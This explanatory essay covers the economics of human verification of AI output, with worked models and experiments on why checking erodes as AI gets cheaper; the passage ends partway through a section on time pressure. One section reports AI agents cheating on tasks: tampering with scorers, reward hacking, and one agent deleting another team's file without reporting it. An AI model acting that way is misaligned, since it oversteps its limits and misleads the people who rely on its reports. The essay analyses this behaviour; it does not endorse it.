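# Economic incentives that erode human verification as AI assistance gets cheaper

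## What it costs to check AI output, and who bears the cost

Verification, or checking, is the human work of finding out whether an AI output is correct and fit for its purpose. Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm owes a client a short memo on the market for a medical device. An AI model gives her a draft with nine sources in three minutes. She then spends 20 minutes checking it, opening each source, finding the passage and comparing it with the sentence in the memo. AI has cut the drafting time from most of a day to three minutes, but it has reduced the checking time much less. She can pass some of the checking to a second model, but then she has to decide how far to trust its report.

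Drafting used to include a good deal of checking. An analyst who writes a memo herself has to read the sources first, and by the time she finishes, she knows which figures are solid and which ones she stretched. If she starts from a finished AI draft, she knows none of this and has to reconstruct the reasoning from source to claim, and she may have only the claim to work from.

### Why checking stays expensive

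Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls this cost the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (The Conversation, 2026). She compares the worker's new position to supervising a very fast and polished intern who hands in good and bad work with the same confidence and bears no responsibility for either.

The burden is partly cognitive. A writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker does not know whether the memo contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If the first six sources hold up, the analyst has some evidence about the other three but cannot be sure of them. Even after checking all nine, she cannot be sure the memo hasn't omitted the client's main competitor, because no citation points to an omission. She stops when she runs out of time or patience. Feigh likens this to airport security, where screeners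 miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that nothing is there.

The time needed for checking is also hard to plan for, because any error found has to be corrected and the work rechecked. Feigh cites research on AI suggestions in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. A tired checker therefore has a reason to hope she finds nothing. Feigh's account also covers motivation, since a checker who finds nothing has no visible progress to show for 20 minutes of work.

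Most of the psychology behind this argument is older than chatbots. Feigh draws on a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read, and on research showing that people find easily readable material more credible. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they don't measure how long it takes to check a memo, and Feigh notes that they establish no universal verification "tax". She also cites a randomized trial, published in 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* attributes the slowdown largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools in that trial are now long out of date, and the 19% should not be applied to current ones.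 The commentary's more durable point is that AI speeds up work when errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but checking can cancel the gain when mistakes are serious and correctness is hard to observe.

Lawyers disagree about whether the cost of checking AI output is new. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that serious legal work is limited by the time, skill and ethical attention that verification demands, and that drafting speed hardly matters; eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) summarizes his case. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* replies that there is no such paradox and that verification was always the lawyer's job. It adds that Yuvaraj overrates how reliable lawyers were without AI and offers no solid data. A reader commented that the job changes when the material to verify is fabricated, and that the problem lies more in legal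 research than in transactional work.

The critic is right that the duty to check drafts is not a cost of AI, since it existed before AI. But AI can make that duty much more expensive to meet, because it produces drafts faster than a junior colleague and makes stranger errors. A junior colleague would occasionally misread a case but would very rarely invent one.

### Who pays for the check, and who pays for the fault

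Suppose the model reports a worldwide sales figure as a national one, so the memo overstates the client's market several times over. The analyst has to make the effort to check the figure, and faces some embarrassment if she doesn't and someone finds the error. Her employer pays for the 20 minutes she spends checking and could lose the fee or the client if the error gets through. The client may hire staff based on the number. The error can also affect later recipients. If the client's finance department copies the figure into a loan application, a bank officer may spend an afternoon trying to trace it. If a public hospital has planned around a product that never arrives, patients and taxpayers lose too.

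The analyst's wage for 20 minutes understates the cost of the check because it leaves out the opportunity cost, which is the value of what the analyst could have done with that time. When a memo took a day to write, 20 minutes of checking took the place of writing a small part of the next one. Now that a draft takes three minutes, the analyst could produce six more drafts in the same 20 minutes. At least for a firm that measures output in drafts, checking has therefore become more expensive even though it takes no longer.

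The cost of a check has to be weighed against the loss it is expected to prevent. That loss depends on the error rate (the share of AI outputs with a fault that matters for their use), the detection rate (the probability that a check finds a fault that is present), and the damage the fault would do. The private benefit of checking is the part of the prevented loss that would have fallen on the person or firm doing the check. For the consulting firm, that part includes the fee, the repair work and its reputation. The total benefit is the expected loss prevented for everyone, which also includes the client's wasted hiring, the bank officer's afternoon and the hospital's planning.

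Some checks cost more than they are worth, both to the firm and in total. If the analyst asks a model for 30 possible names for an internal project, nobody gains from 20 minutes of scrutiny, so it makes sense to skip it. Checking is insufficient when a check is skipped even though its total benefit exceeds its cost. This happens easily when the private benefit is smaller than the total benefit, because the firm compares the cost only with its own share of the loss.

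Economists use two terms for the ways a decision can leave out costs that fall on others. An externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The bank bore such a cost, since it never dealt with the consulting firm and could not have asked it for more care. Moral hazard means taking less care because others bear part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. The client did deal with the firm, and may even have paid extra for a careful memo, but could not tell from the memo whether anyone had checked it. The analyst's manager has the same difficulty, since he sees the memo but not the reading behind it. If the firm had to show its checking, the client could refuse to pay for a careless memo, but the bank would still have no say.

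The paper *AI Debt* describes this pattern by adapting the software engineering term "technical debt", which means shortcuts that somebody must repair later. In its framework, unvalidated AI work has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but the burden often falls on someone other than the debtor. Workers themselves can bear that burden. Feigh recalls what the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985 as the responsibility-authority double bind, in which automation has the practical authority over a piece of work while a human stays responsible for it. For example, the analyst whose employer has planned her day around three-minute drafts signs a memo that she had little chance to control.

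### People as monitors

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the machine.

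"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) gives limited attention as one reason people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

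The second reason is that the operator may lack the competence to check the computer. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. He cannot follow the computer's steps in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, he has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

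The half-hour limit comes from people watching displays and does not carry over directly to a memo. The analyst can take a break and reread the page, so her difficulty is mostly the expense. The argument from competence carries over better. When a model produces an analysis that she could not have produced and cannot follow, another hour of reading may not help her. Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

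Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement arose. She also reported a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance worsened the whole system's performance. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

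Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, traced Bainbridge's influence through three decades of research and accident investigations and concluded that the problems she raised remained open. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists automation complacency and automation bias among the lines of research that Bainbridge's paper influenced. The two overlap, and some researchers would merge them, but they affect checking differently. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. For example, after 40 clean memos, an analyst stops opening the sources, so nobody does the 20-minute check. Automation bias is favouring an automated recommendation over other evidence, including evidence that it is wrong. In this case the analyst opens the source, finds 4% where the memo has 14%,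 and assumes that she has the wrong table, so the firm has paid for the check and the error still reaches the client.

### Faults that look like success

In December 2026, the leading AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of their work is good, but how much is not depends heavily on the model. This month the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range, cheated in 62.8%.

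Cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a run in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who gave the order would have seen the free space and a completed task.

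These rates leave out honest mistakes and come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote for the purpose, so they are not error rates for memos. The confidence intervals are also wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the rates range from under 1% to over 60%, a spread far too large for that uncertainty to explain, so a firm cannot set its level of checking for "AI" in general.

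This kind of cheating is usually called reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and notes that detection typically relies on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants detectable shortcuts in the test tasks, so that a program can register when an agent takes one. This works for measuring models, but an analyst checking a real memo has no planted shortcuts to look for.

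The more of the work an error leaves looking right, the longer it takes to find. A crash is obvious immediately. An invented source takes a minute to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. Discovering that a real source does not support the claim takes several minutes of reading, and discovering that an analysis omits a competitor may take an afternoon of fresh research. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller compensates for a growing failure and so hides the trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

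When bad outputs show no obvious signs of error, the checker cannot use clumsy prose or failed tests to pick out suspicious cases, so she has to check every output in full. At the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, she would go through 125 runs, on average, for each one in which the agent cheated. If she never misses one, that takes about 42 hours at 20 minutes a run, compared with about half an hour at the highest rate.

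## How a worker decides whether to check

A worker who considers only her own costs and losses checks an AI output when

error rate × detection rate × loss she bears > cost of checking.

The left side is her private benefit of checking. If we replace her loss with everyone's loss, the left side becomes the total benefit, and the same comparison shows whether the check is worth making overall.

### The memo in numbers

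The analyst and her market memo can again serve as an example, with invented figures. Checking the memo takes her 20 minutes, which costs her $30 at $90 an hour. If the memo has a fault, the check finds it 80% of the time. A faulty memo does $5,000 of damage, and she bears 10% of that, or $500, through a smaller bonus and a worse reputation.

If a check costs a worker $30 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs her $500, she gains from checking only when the error rate is above 7.5% ($30 ÷ (0.8 × $500)). Each missed error costs everyone together $5,000, so checking is worthwhile overall when the error rate is above 0.75%. Between these two rates, she checks too little. At a 5% error rate, for example, a $30 check prevents an average of $200 in total losses but only $20 of her own. Below 0.75%, she is right to skip the check because it costs more than the total losses it would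 prevent.

The detection rate matters as much as the error rate, because a worker who catches fewer faults has less reason to check. If the analyst knew little about medical devices and caught only 40% of faults, her threshold would double to 15% and the threshold for everyone would double to 1.5%.

The rule also leaves out the cost of repairing a fault. If each repair costs her $100 of work, finding a fault saves her $400, and her threshold rises from 7.5% to about 9.4%. The threshold for everyone hardly changes, from 0.75% to 0.77%, because $100 is small next to $5,000. The research that Feigh cites on laborious fixes is consistent with this.

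| Error rate of the AI | Her gain from a $30 check | Everyone's gain from it | What she does | Faulty memos delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $400 | Checks | 2% |
| 8% | $32 | $320 | Checks | 1.6% |
| 7% | $28 | $280 | Skips | 7% |
| 2% | $8 | $80 | Skips | 2% |
| 0.5% | $2 | $20 | Skips, efficiently | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 7%, the analyst stops checking, and the share of faulty memos she delivers rises from 1.6% to 7%. The average loss per memo, including the cost of any check, rises from $110 to $350. The share of faulty memos does not return to 1.6% until the AI's own error rate falls that low. In a real firm the change would be more gradual, because workers differ in skill and in what they stand to lose, so they would stop checking at different error rates.

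### Where the price of AI comes in

The rule does not include the price of the AI, because the draft already exists when the analyst decides whether to check it, and her decision can't change what it cost. If the error rate, detection rate and loss at stake are the same, a 20-minute check is worth as much on a draft that cost a few cents as on one that cost a day's wages.

Cheap AI affects checking indirectly. It can raise the value of the analyst's time. If she could use the 20 minutes to produce other work worth $60, both thresholds double. It can also lower fees, and a firm that earns less from a memo has less to lose when the client refuses to pay. Finally, it increases the number of memos.

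The increase in volume can offset a large improvement in quality. Suppose the analyst used to deliver 10 memos a month from an AI with a 10% error rate. She checked them all, since 10% is above her threshold, but missed 20% of the faults, so on average 0.2 faulty memos a month got through. Now she delivers 50 memos a month from an AI with a 2% error rate and no longer checks them, so on average one faulty memo a month gets through. In both cases 2% of the memos she delivers are faulty, so the fivefold rise in faults comes entirely from volume.

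More faults do not by themselves mean that anyone is worse off, because clients also get 40 more memos. The proper comparison is with checking all 50 memos, which would cost $1,500 a month and prevent 0.8 faulty memos, saving $4,000. She skips the checks because her share of that saving is only $400.

### Accepting an answer or working it out again

Formal models of this decision often leave out checking. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts an AI recommendation or ignores it and solves the task herself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same choice to explain overreliance, which is accepting AI output when the person's own judgement would have done better.

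Their model has five quantities. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the person is right if she solves the task. A correct final answer earns her γ and a wrong one costs her β. Solving the task takes effort worth λ, while accepting takes none. Her expected payoffs are:

- Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. The −β in both lines cancels, which leaves P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

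P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the most accuracy she will give up to avoid the effort. Suppose the analyst needs one market estimate for her memo. She would get it right 95% of the time, and the hour it takes would cost her $90. A right estimate earns her $200 and a wrong one costs her $300, so γ + β is $500 and λ/(γ + β) is 0.18. She therefore accepts the estimate of any AI that is right at least 77% of the time. Losing 18 percentage points of accuracy costs her $90 on average, the same as the hour of work, so she can make this choice without any bias or false belief.

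Holstein and colleagues call this gap a misalignment that vanishes only when effort is free. That seems too strong, because some gains in accuracy are not worth an hour of work. If a wrong estimate does $5,000 of damage in total, the gap that accounts for everyone's loss is 90/5,000, or 1.8 points, and accepting makes sense overall once the AI is right at least 93.2% of the time. An analyst who accepts estimates from an AI that is right 94% of the time is overrelying on it by the usual definition, but she is using her time well. If the AI is right only 80% of the time, accepting is still in her interest, but it costs the others far more than she saves.

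As a remedy, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving the task correctly without the AI, and they tested it on 180 people. A bonus of λ/P_H, about $95 in this example, closes the gap completely. But it overcorrects, at least by the standard of total benefit, because the analyst would then spend an hour costing $90 to replace an AI that is right 94% of the time, and the gain of one percentage point in accuracy is worth $50 to everyone combined.

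The rule compares accepting a draft with redoing the task, and it doesn't include a detection rate. This matters for long tasks. Rewriting the whole memo would take the analyst about seven hours and cost her $630, which is more than the $500 she could lose. The threshold for P_AI falls below zero, so she would accept any draft, however bad, rather than write one herself. She would still spend $30 to check a draft if more than 7.5% of drafts were faulty.

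Bansal and colleagues used the same model to argue that a less accurate AI could make a better partner. If people discard the AI's answer whenever it is unsure, its accuracy matters only in the cases where they accept. They trained two types of AI model on six datasets to maximize the human–AI team's expected payoff. That expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the payoff computed from actual right and wrong answers fell in nine. Their simulated person behaved identically whenever the AI stated the same confidence, so the experiment shows how the objective changes an AI model but not how people respond to it.

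### Effort only when the AI is unsure

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a different reason why a better AI may produce worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or bad. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores, with density a × s^(a−1), and bad candidates tend to get low ones, with density a × (1 − s)^(a−1), where a measures the AI's precision. When a is 1, the score is noise. As a grows without limit, the score comes to distinguish good candidates from bad ones perfectly.

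The recruiter combines the score with the share p of candidates who are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this candidate is good, called the posterior, is

P = p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)].

The worker can now check the answer or act on her posterior P, the probability she assigns to one of the two possible answers. Checking costs C, which is less than one half, and always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so checking gives her 1 − C. If she doesn't check, she picks the likelier answer and is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

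A more precise AI pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. Errors can occur only among the candidates she leaves to the AI. There are none if the AI is useless, because she examines everyone, or if it is perfect, even though she examines nobody. Between these extremes, the joint accuracy of recruiter and AI falls and then rises as the AI becomes more precise.

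Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. An AI with a = 2 would be right 75% of the time on its own, and every posterior from 0 to 1 is equally common. The recruiter follows the AI for the 40% of candidates whose posterior is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The AI is right about 90% of the time on those candidates, so 4% of all her decisions are wrong and joint accuracy is 96%. With an AI that is right 82% of the time on its own, joint accuracy falls to 95.7%. With one that is right 94% of the time on its own, it rises to 97.8%.

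The recruiter gains from the 75% AI despite the errors. Compared with examining everyone, she saves 0.08 in effort and loses 0.04 from wrong decisions. But wrong decisions can also harm others. In this example, the saving in effort stops being worthwhile overall once the total loss from a wrong decision, including the harm to others, is more than twice her own loss.

The U-shape depends on the assumption that effort yields certainty, but Dell'Acqua's own field experiment with recruiters is evidence against it. The recruiters were judging mathematical ability from CVs, and trying harder could not have made them certain. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the regression tables that recruiters without AI were right about 72% of the time. The two imperfect AIs were right about 75% and 85% of the time on their own.

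Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification and says that without it the curve would be J-shaped. Accuracy would still dip at first, but it would end up higher with a perfect AI than with a useless one. The dip may be very small. Suppose effort makes the recruiter right 72% of the time and costs her 0.05. She follows the AI only when its answer is at least 67% likely to be right, so joint accuracy cannot fall more than five points below her own. With the 75% AI from the worked case, joint accuracy would rise from 72% to about 80%.

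Another theorem in Dell'Acqua's paper depends on the same assumption, that effort leads to the truth. It states that distrust of AI never makes decisions less accurate, because distrust leads to effort. But a recruiter who is right 72% of the time will make less accurate decisions whenever distrust leads her to set aside the advice of an AI that is right 85% of the time.

The conclusion that people put in less effort as AI improves still holds without the assumption. Whether accuracy also falls depends on how much more accurate than the AI a person is when she tries. An analyst who opens a source and compares two figures may be close to certain of getting the right answer, so the model fits her case better than the recruiters'.

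### Choosing whether to delegate and how hard to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, combine the choice of whether to use AI with the choice of how much to check. A worker can do a task by hand, or delegate it to an AI and put in some amount of checking effort s between 0 and 1. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her gain from checking, which they call the verification surplus, is

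(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s).

Here 1 − p_a is the AI's error rate, φ(s) is the detection rate at effort s, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The bracket is the value to her of finding an error, p_w(b + ℓ) − C_w, where p_w is the probability that her own attempt succeeds, b is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and C_w is the cost of her attempt. This is the memo rule with the cost and risk of a repair included.

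If running the AI is free, a worker who delegates without checking saves C_w and loses (b + ℓ) × (p_w − p_a). The saving exceeds the loss exactly when she should accept under the rule of Holstein and colleagues. The model therefore contains both rules, and the worker adds the two gains to decide whether to delegate.

The worker's total gain is proportional to the share of work she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing. She therefore does all the work herself, delegates it all and checks the output, or delegates it all without checking. A small change in the AI or in her skill can make her switch abruptly from one of these options to another.

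One such switch follows from the values that Huang and colleagues use for illustration. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who is right 75% of the time by hand. Consider a worker for whom doing the task by hand takes 1.25 units of effort, measured on the same scale, and who finds only about 17% of the AI's errors even when she puts full effort into checking. Suppose first that the AI is right 65% of the time. Unchecked delegation saves her 1.25 in effort but loses her 14 × 0.10 = 1.40 through extra failures, leaving her 0.15 worse off. Checking cannot make up the difference, because even the first small amount of effort spent on it returns only 0.65 per unit. She therefore does the task by hand.

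When the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating without checking still saves her 1.25, but the extra failures lose her only 14 × 0.05 = 0.70, for a net gain of 0.55. The return on checking also drops to 0.56 per unit of cost. She therefore delegates the whole task and checks nothing, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%.

Her employer has more at stake. In the same set of values, success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. The table below gives the results for her and for a colleague who works equally fast but would find about 62% of errors at full effort.

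| | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | Works by hand; 75% correct; worth 7.1 to the employer | Delegates unchecked; 70% correct; worth 6.2 |
| Strong checker | Delegates and checks; 80% correct; worth 8.4 | Delegates and checks; 82% correct; worth 9.0 |

The same improvement in AI helps the employer with one worker but hurts the employer with the other. The weak checker stops checking once the AI's accuracy passes about 66%, and her employer is then worse off than with no AI until accuracy reaches about 74%. She also stops checking if she mistakenly believes that the 65% accurate AI is right 70% of the time, and then only 65% of her tasks come out correct.

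Training in checking can also backfire. If the weak checker learns to find about a third of errors at full effort, then when the AI is 65% accurate, delegating with some checking becomes slightly better for her than working by hand. She switches to delegating, and the share of her tasks done correctly falls from 75% to about 71%. Her employer benefits only once she improves a good deal more.

Rewards for success have similarly uneven effects. Huang and colleagues consider an employer who gives the worker part of its own benefit from each success. With the AI at 65%, a weak checker who works a little more slowly, so that the task costs her 1.45, delegates without checking, and her work is worth 4.9 to the employer. As the reward rises to 0.5, her behaviour doesn't change, and the value falls to about 4.6 because the employer pays her more. Just above 0.5, she goes back to manual work and the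 value jumps to about 6.7. Raising the reward further only reduces the value, which at a reward of 3 is 4.8, slightly below where it started. The jump reflects a real gain in correct work, while part of the later decline is money moving from employer to worker, which is no loss to the two of them together.

Paying workers for checking itself avoids some of these problems, if the employer can observe the checking. Huang and colleagues find that a small payment per unit of checking effort makes more workers choose checked delegation. The payment they consider would not change the weak checker's choice in the example, because it covers a fifth of the cost of checking and her return is too low to cover the rest.

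The switches are abrupt partly because the model assumes that gains are proportional to the share delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate part of their work and the change is smoother. Mixing easy and hard tasks also smooths it. In both versions, some workers still delegate when their employer would prefer they didn't.

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to only 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, counting a case as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of experts. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. They inferred from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They had excluded cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI. The clinician also took longer with AI than without it, and assisted work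 is faster in the model only because they subtracted an estimate of time spent on the interface. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model, and it can't show that workers choose the way the model assumes.

### What changes over time

These models describe a single decision by a worker whose skill and beliefs are fixed, but in practice each decision affects later ones. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a costly action that people choose repeatedly, updating their trust in the AI from the outcomes they see. Skipping a check changes which outcomes they see. Suppose the analyst believes that 5% of drafts are faulty, but 12% are. If she knew the true rate, she would check and gain $18 per memo on average. Because she doesn't check, she learns of a fault only if a client complains. A check therefore has some value beyond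 the current memo, as a source of information about the AI, and the static rule omits that value.

In the model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers lose skill when they leave a task to a working AI, and a firm can give up some current output to keep them engaged and preserve the skill for when the AI fails. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practise it. In the model, the most a worker can narrow her skill gap in one period shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfect reliability. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also makes skill depend on past effort, and adds that workers may have to commit their effort before they know how good the AI's output is, as the analyst must when a faulty memo looks the same as a sound one.

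*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models such feedback in a person who relies more on AI when it performs better and who loses skill through disuse. In the model, two people with the same AI can end up with different levels of skill and reliance, depending on where they began. Models of this kind assume that disuse erodes skill, and direct evidence for this is limited. A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that detection of growths in procedures without AI declined after clinics introduced AI assistance. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and finding growths is a different skill from checking an AI's report.

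If checking skill does decline in this way, the analyst's threshold for checking memos rises. Suppose she goes a year without checking and her detection rate drops from 80% to 40%. Her threshold rises from 7.5% to 15%. If the AI's error rate then returns to 10% on a new kind of memo, checking will no longer be worthwhile for her, even though she used to check every draft at that error rate.

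## Experiments on AI accuracy, time pressure and rewards for care

The models above assume that a worker skips a check because it isn't worth it to her. Psychologists who study automation have more often blamed lapses of attention, in which she means to watch the machine but her mind wanders. A bigger stake in the outcome should bring back the checks if she is skipping them by choice, but if her attention fails, it may only make her read for longer and still miss the fault.

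### Complacency and rare faults

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed several decades of experiments on how people supervise automation, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In a typical experiment, a person steers a simulated aircraft and manages its fuel while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. The system occasionally fails to detect a malfunction, and the person is supposed to catch it. People caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

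The competing tasks make this finding ambiguous, because an operator who stops watching a reliable system to concentrate on the steering may be making sensible use of limited attention. The psychologist Neville Moray had already objected that even an operator who looks at every display as often as she should will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show that someone monitors too little, researchers first have to work out how much monitoring would have been worthwhile, and few did so in the early experiments.

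Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, studied how hard people look for something they rarely find. Participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, roughly as a baggage screener does. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

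Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used a harder search, closer to real baggage, and found that people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reported that when tools were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but were no worse at telling tools from other objects. Several attempts to talk or train people out of this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped.

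If people miss rare AI faults as they miss rare tools, they catch a smaller share of faults as the AI improves. Suppose the analyst misses faults at the rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found. When her AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of faulty memos she delivers after checking falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. Her clients are better off, but that share falls by a factor of only about five, while the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten. At the 1% error rate, a check prevents $35 of total damage on average, instead of the $42 it would prevent if her detection rate had not fallen, and it still costs $30.

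These amounts are only illustrative. People in the search experiments spent seconds on each image, while the analyst spends 20 minutes on nine sources and knows what a matching figure looks like.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of whether people put in less effort as AI improves is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged $40.25. Each recruiter had to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from the records of an international skills test, so every decision had a right answer, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

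One group worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and were told which. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The results below cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The result for each AI is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
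|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The score from 1 to 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters scored about 0.2 points higher with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two AIs had the same effect, was 0.06, or 0.05 after adjustment for experience and initial accuracy. For the decisions alone, the gap was one percentage point and the p-value was about 0.5, so there is no real evidence that recruiters chose better with the weaker AI.

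The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on an application with the 75% AI than with the 85% one. But the difference in how much of the CV they clicked to open was well within chance.

Recruiters with the better AI (85%) spent only 1.4 seconds less per application than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it hard to accept Dell'Acqua's description of the recruiters with the better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel". This group's accuracy also did not fall in the second half of the task, as it might have if their attention were running out. The experiment is better evidence that a mediocre AI made people work harder than that a good AI made them stop. Recruiters also had enough time, since 44 applications at 20 to 30 seconds each take 15 to 22 minutes of a paid hour.

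Collins raises a more basic objection. The stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but accuracy was 74% when a recruiter could overrule it. As a rough estimate from the averages in the table, recruiters overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations, and the accuracy figures fit only if about 18 of the overridden recommendations were right and 8 were wrong. More overrides of that kind would have made the decisions worse. With the 75% AI, the recruiters' good and bad changes roughly cancelled out, so they were about as accurate as the AI alone.

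Collins also notes that the two descriptions differed in their wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the figure or the wording could have changed their behaviour. He expects the accuracy result not to replicate and has more confidence in the results on time and effort.

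Recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience gained more from the 75% AI than their less experienced colleagues did, but less from the nearly perfect one, apparently because they kept trusting their own judgement. The subgroups are small, so the contrast is only suggestive.

On balance, the recruiters seem to have worked harder when the AI left more room for improvement, as the models predict, although the CVs contained little more for them to find.

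### Time limits

A deadline can reduce checking because time spent on a check has to come from other work, or simply because people feel rushed. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, mainly tested the effect of feeling rushed. They gave people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Some people saw timers that counted down the session and suggested 60 seconds for each puzzle, though nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out.

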